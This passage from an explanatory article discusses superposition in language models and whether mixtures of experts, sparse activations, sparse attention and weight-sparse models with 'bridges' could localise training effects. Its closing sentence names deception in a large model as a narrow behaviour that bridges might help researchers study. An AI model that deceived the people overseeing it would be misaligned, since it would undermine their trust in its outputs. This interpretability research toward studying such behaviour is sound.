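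If superposition works this way in language models, removing it without losing features requires adding dimensions. The vocabulary alone has more than 50,000 tokens in many models, while the residual stream has at most a few thousand dimensions in the models Liu and colleagues had in mind. Computation would need more room too, judging by the tiny transformer Turner and colleagues rewrote for the Transformer Circuits Thread.

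This may also explain why experts are so much more efficient than sparse weights. Experts add neurons but leave features overlapping in the residual stream, so the model keeps both the benefit of superposition and the interference there.

Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could encourage superposition, rather than reduce it, to get more ability from smaller models. Developers who compete on cost would then have a reason to increase feature sharing. The toy autoencoders made of experts showed a similar conflict, since the dense network had more overlap but a lower error than the expert network of the same total size.

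### What developers could use now

Mixtures of experts are the only option here that is already common in large commercial models. A developer who has one can train only the experts that matter for the new data, freeze the shared parts, and then test whether unrelated skills have changed. Someone training a new model could limit each document to a pool of experts, either from the start or near the end of pretraining, as in EMO. This requires no new hardware, but whether it reduces side effects is still untested.

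Sparse activations are also practical for a new model, and they save money when run with the GPU routines of Cetin and colleagues. Nobody has shown that sparse activations reduce side effects in large language models. Sparse attention is further from routine use, but developers could try it on existing models with billions of parameters, because LoRA fine-tuning is enough to produce it.

Models with almost all their weights at zero remain research tools, and sparse factorizations of dense models are mainly useful for analysis. Gao and colleagues hope to build weight-sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, and to try combining sparse weights with experts. They have also trained small sparse models alongside dense ones, using learned maps called *bridges* to translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark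 type and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Researchers could use bridges to study a narrow behaviour such as deception in a large model without making the whole model sparse, but the dense model's own features would still overlap as much as before.
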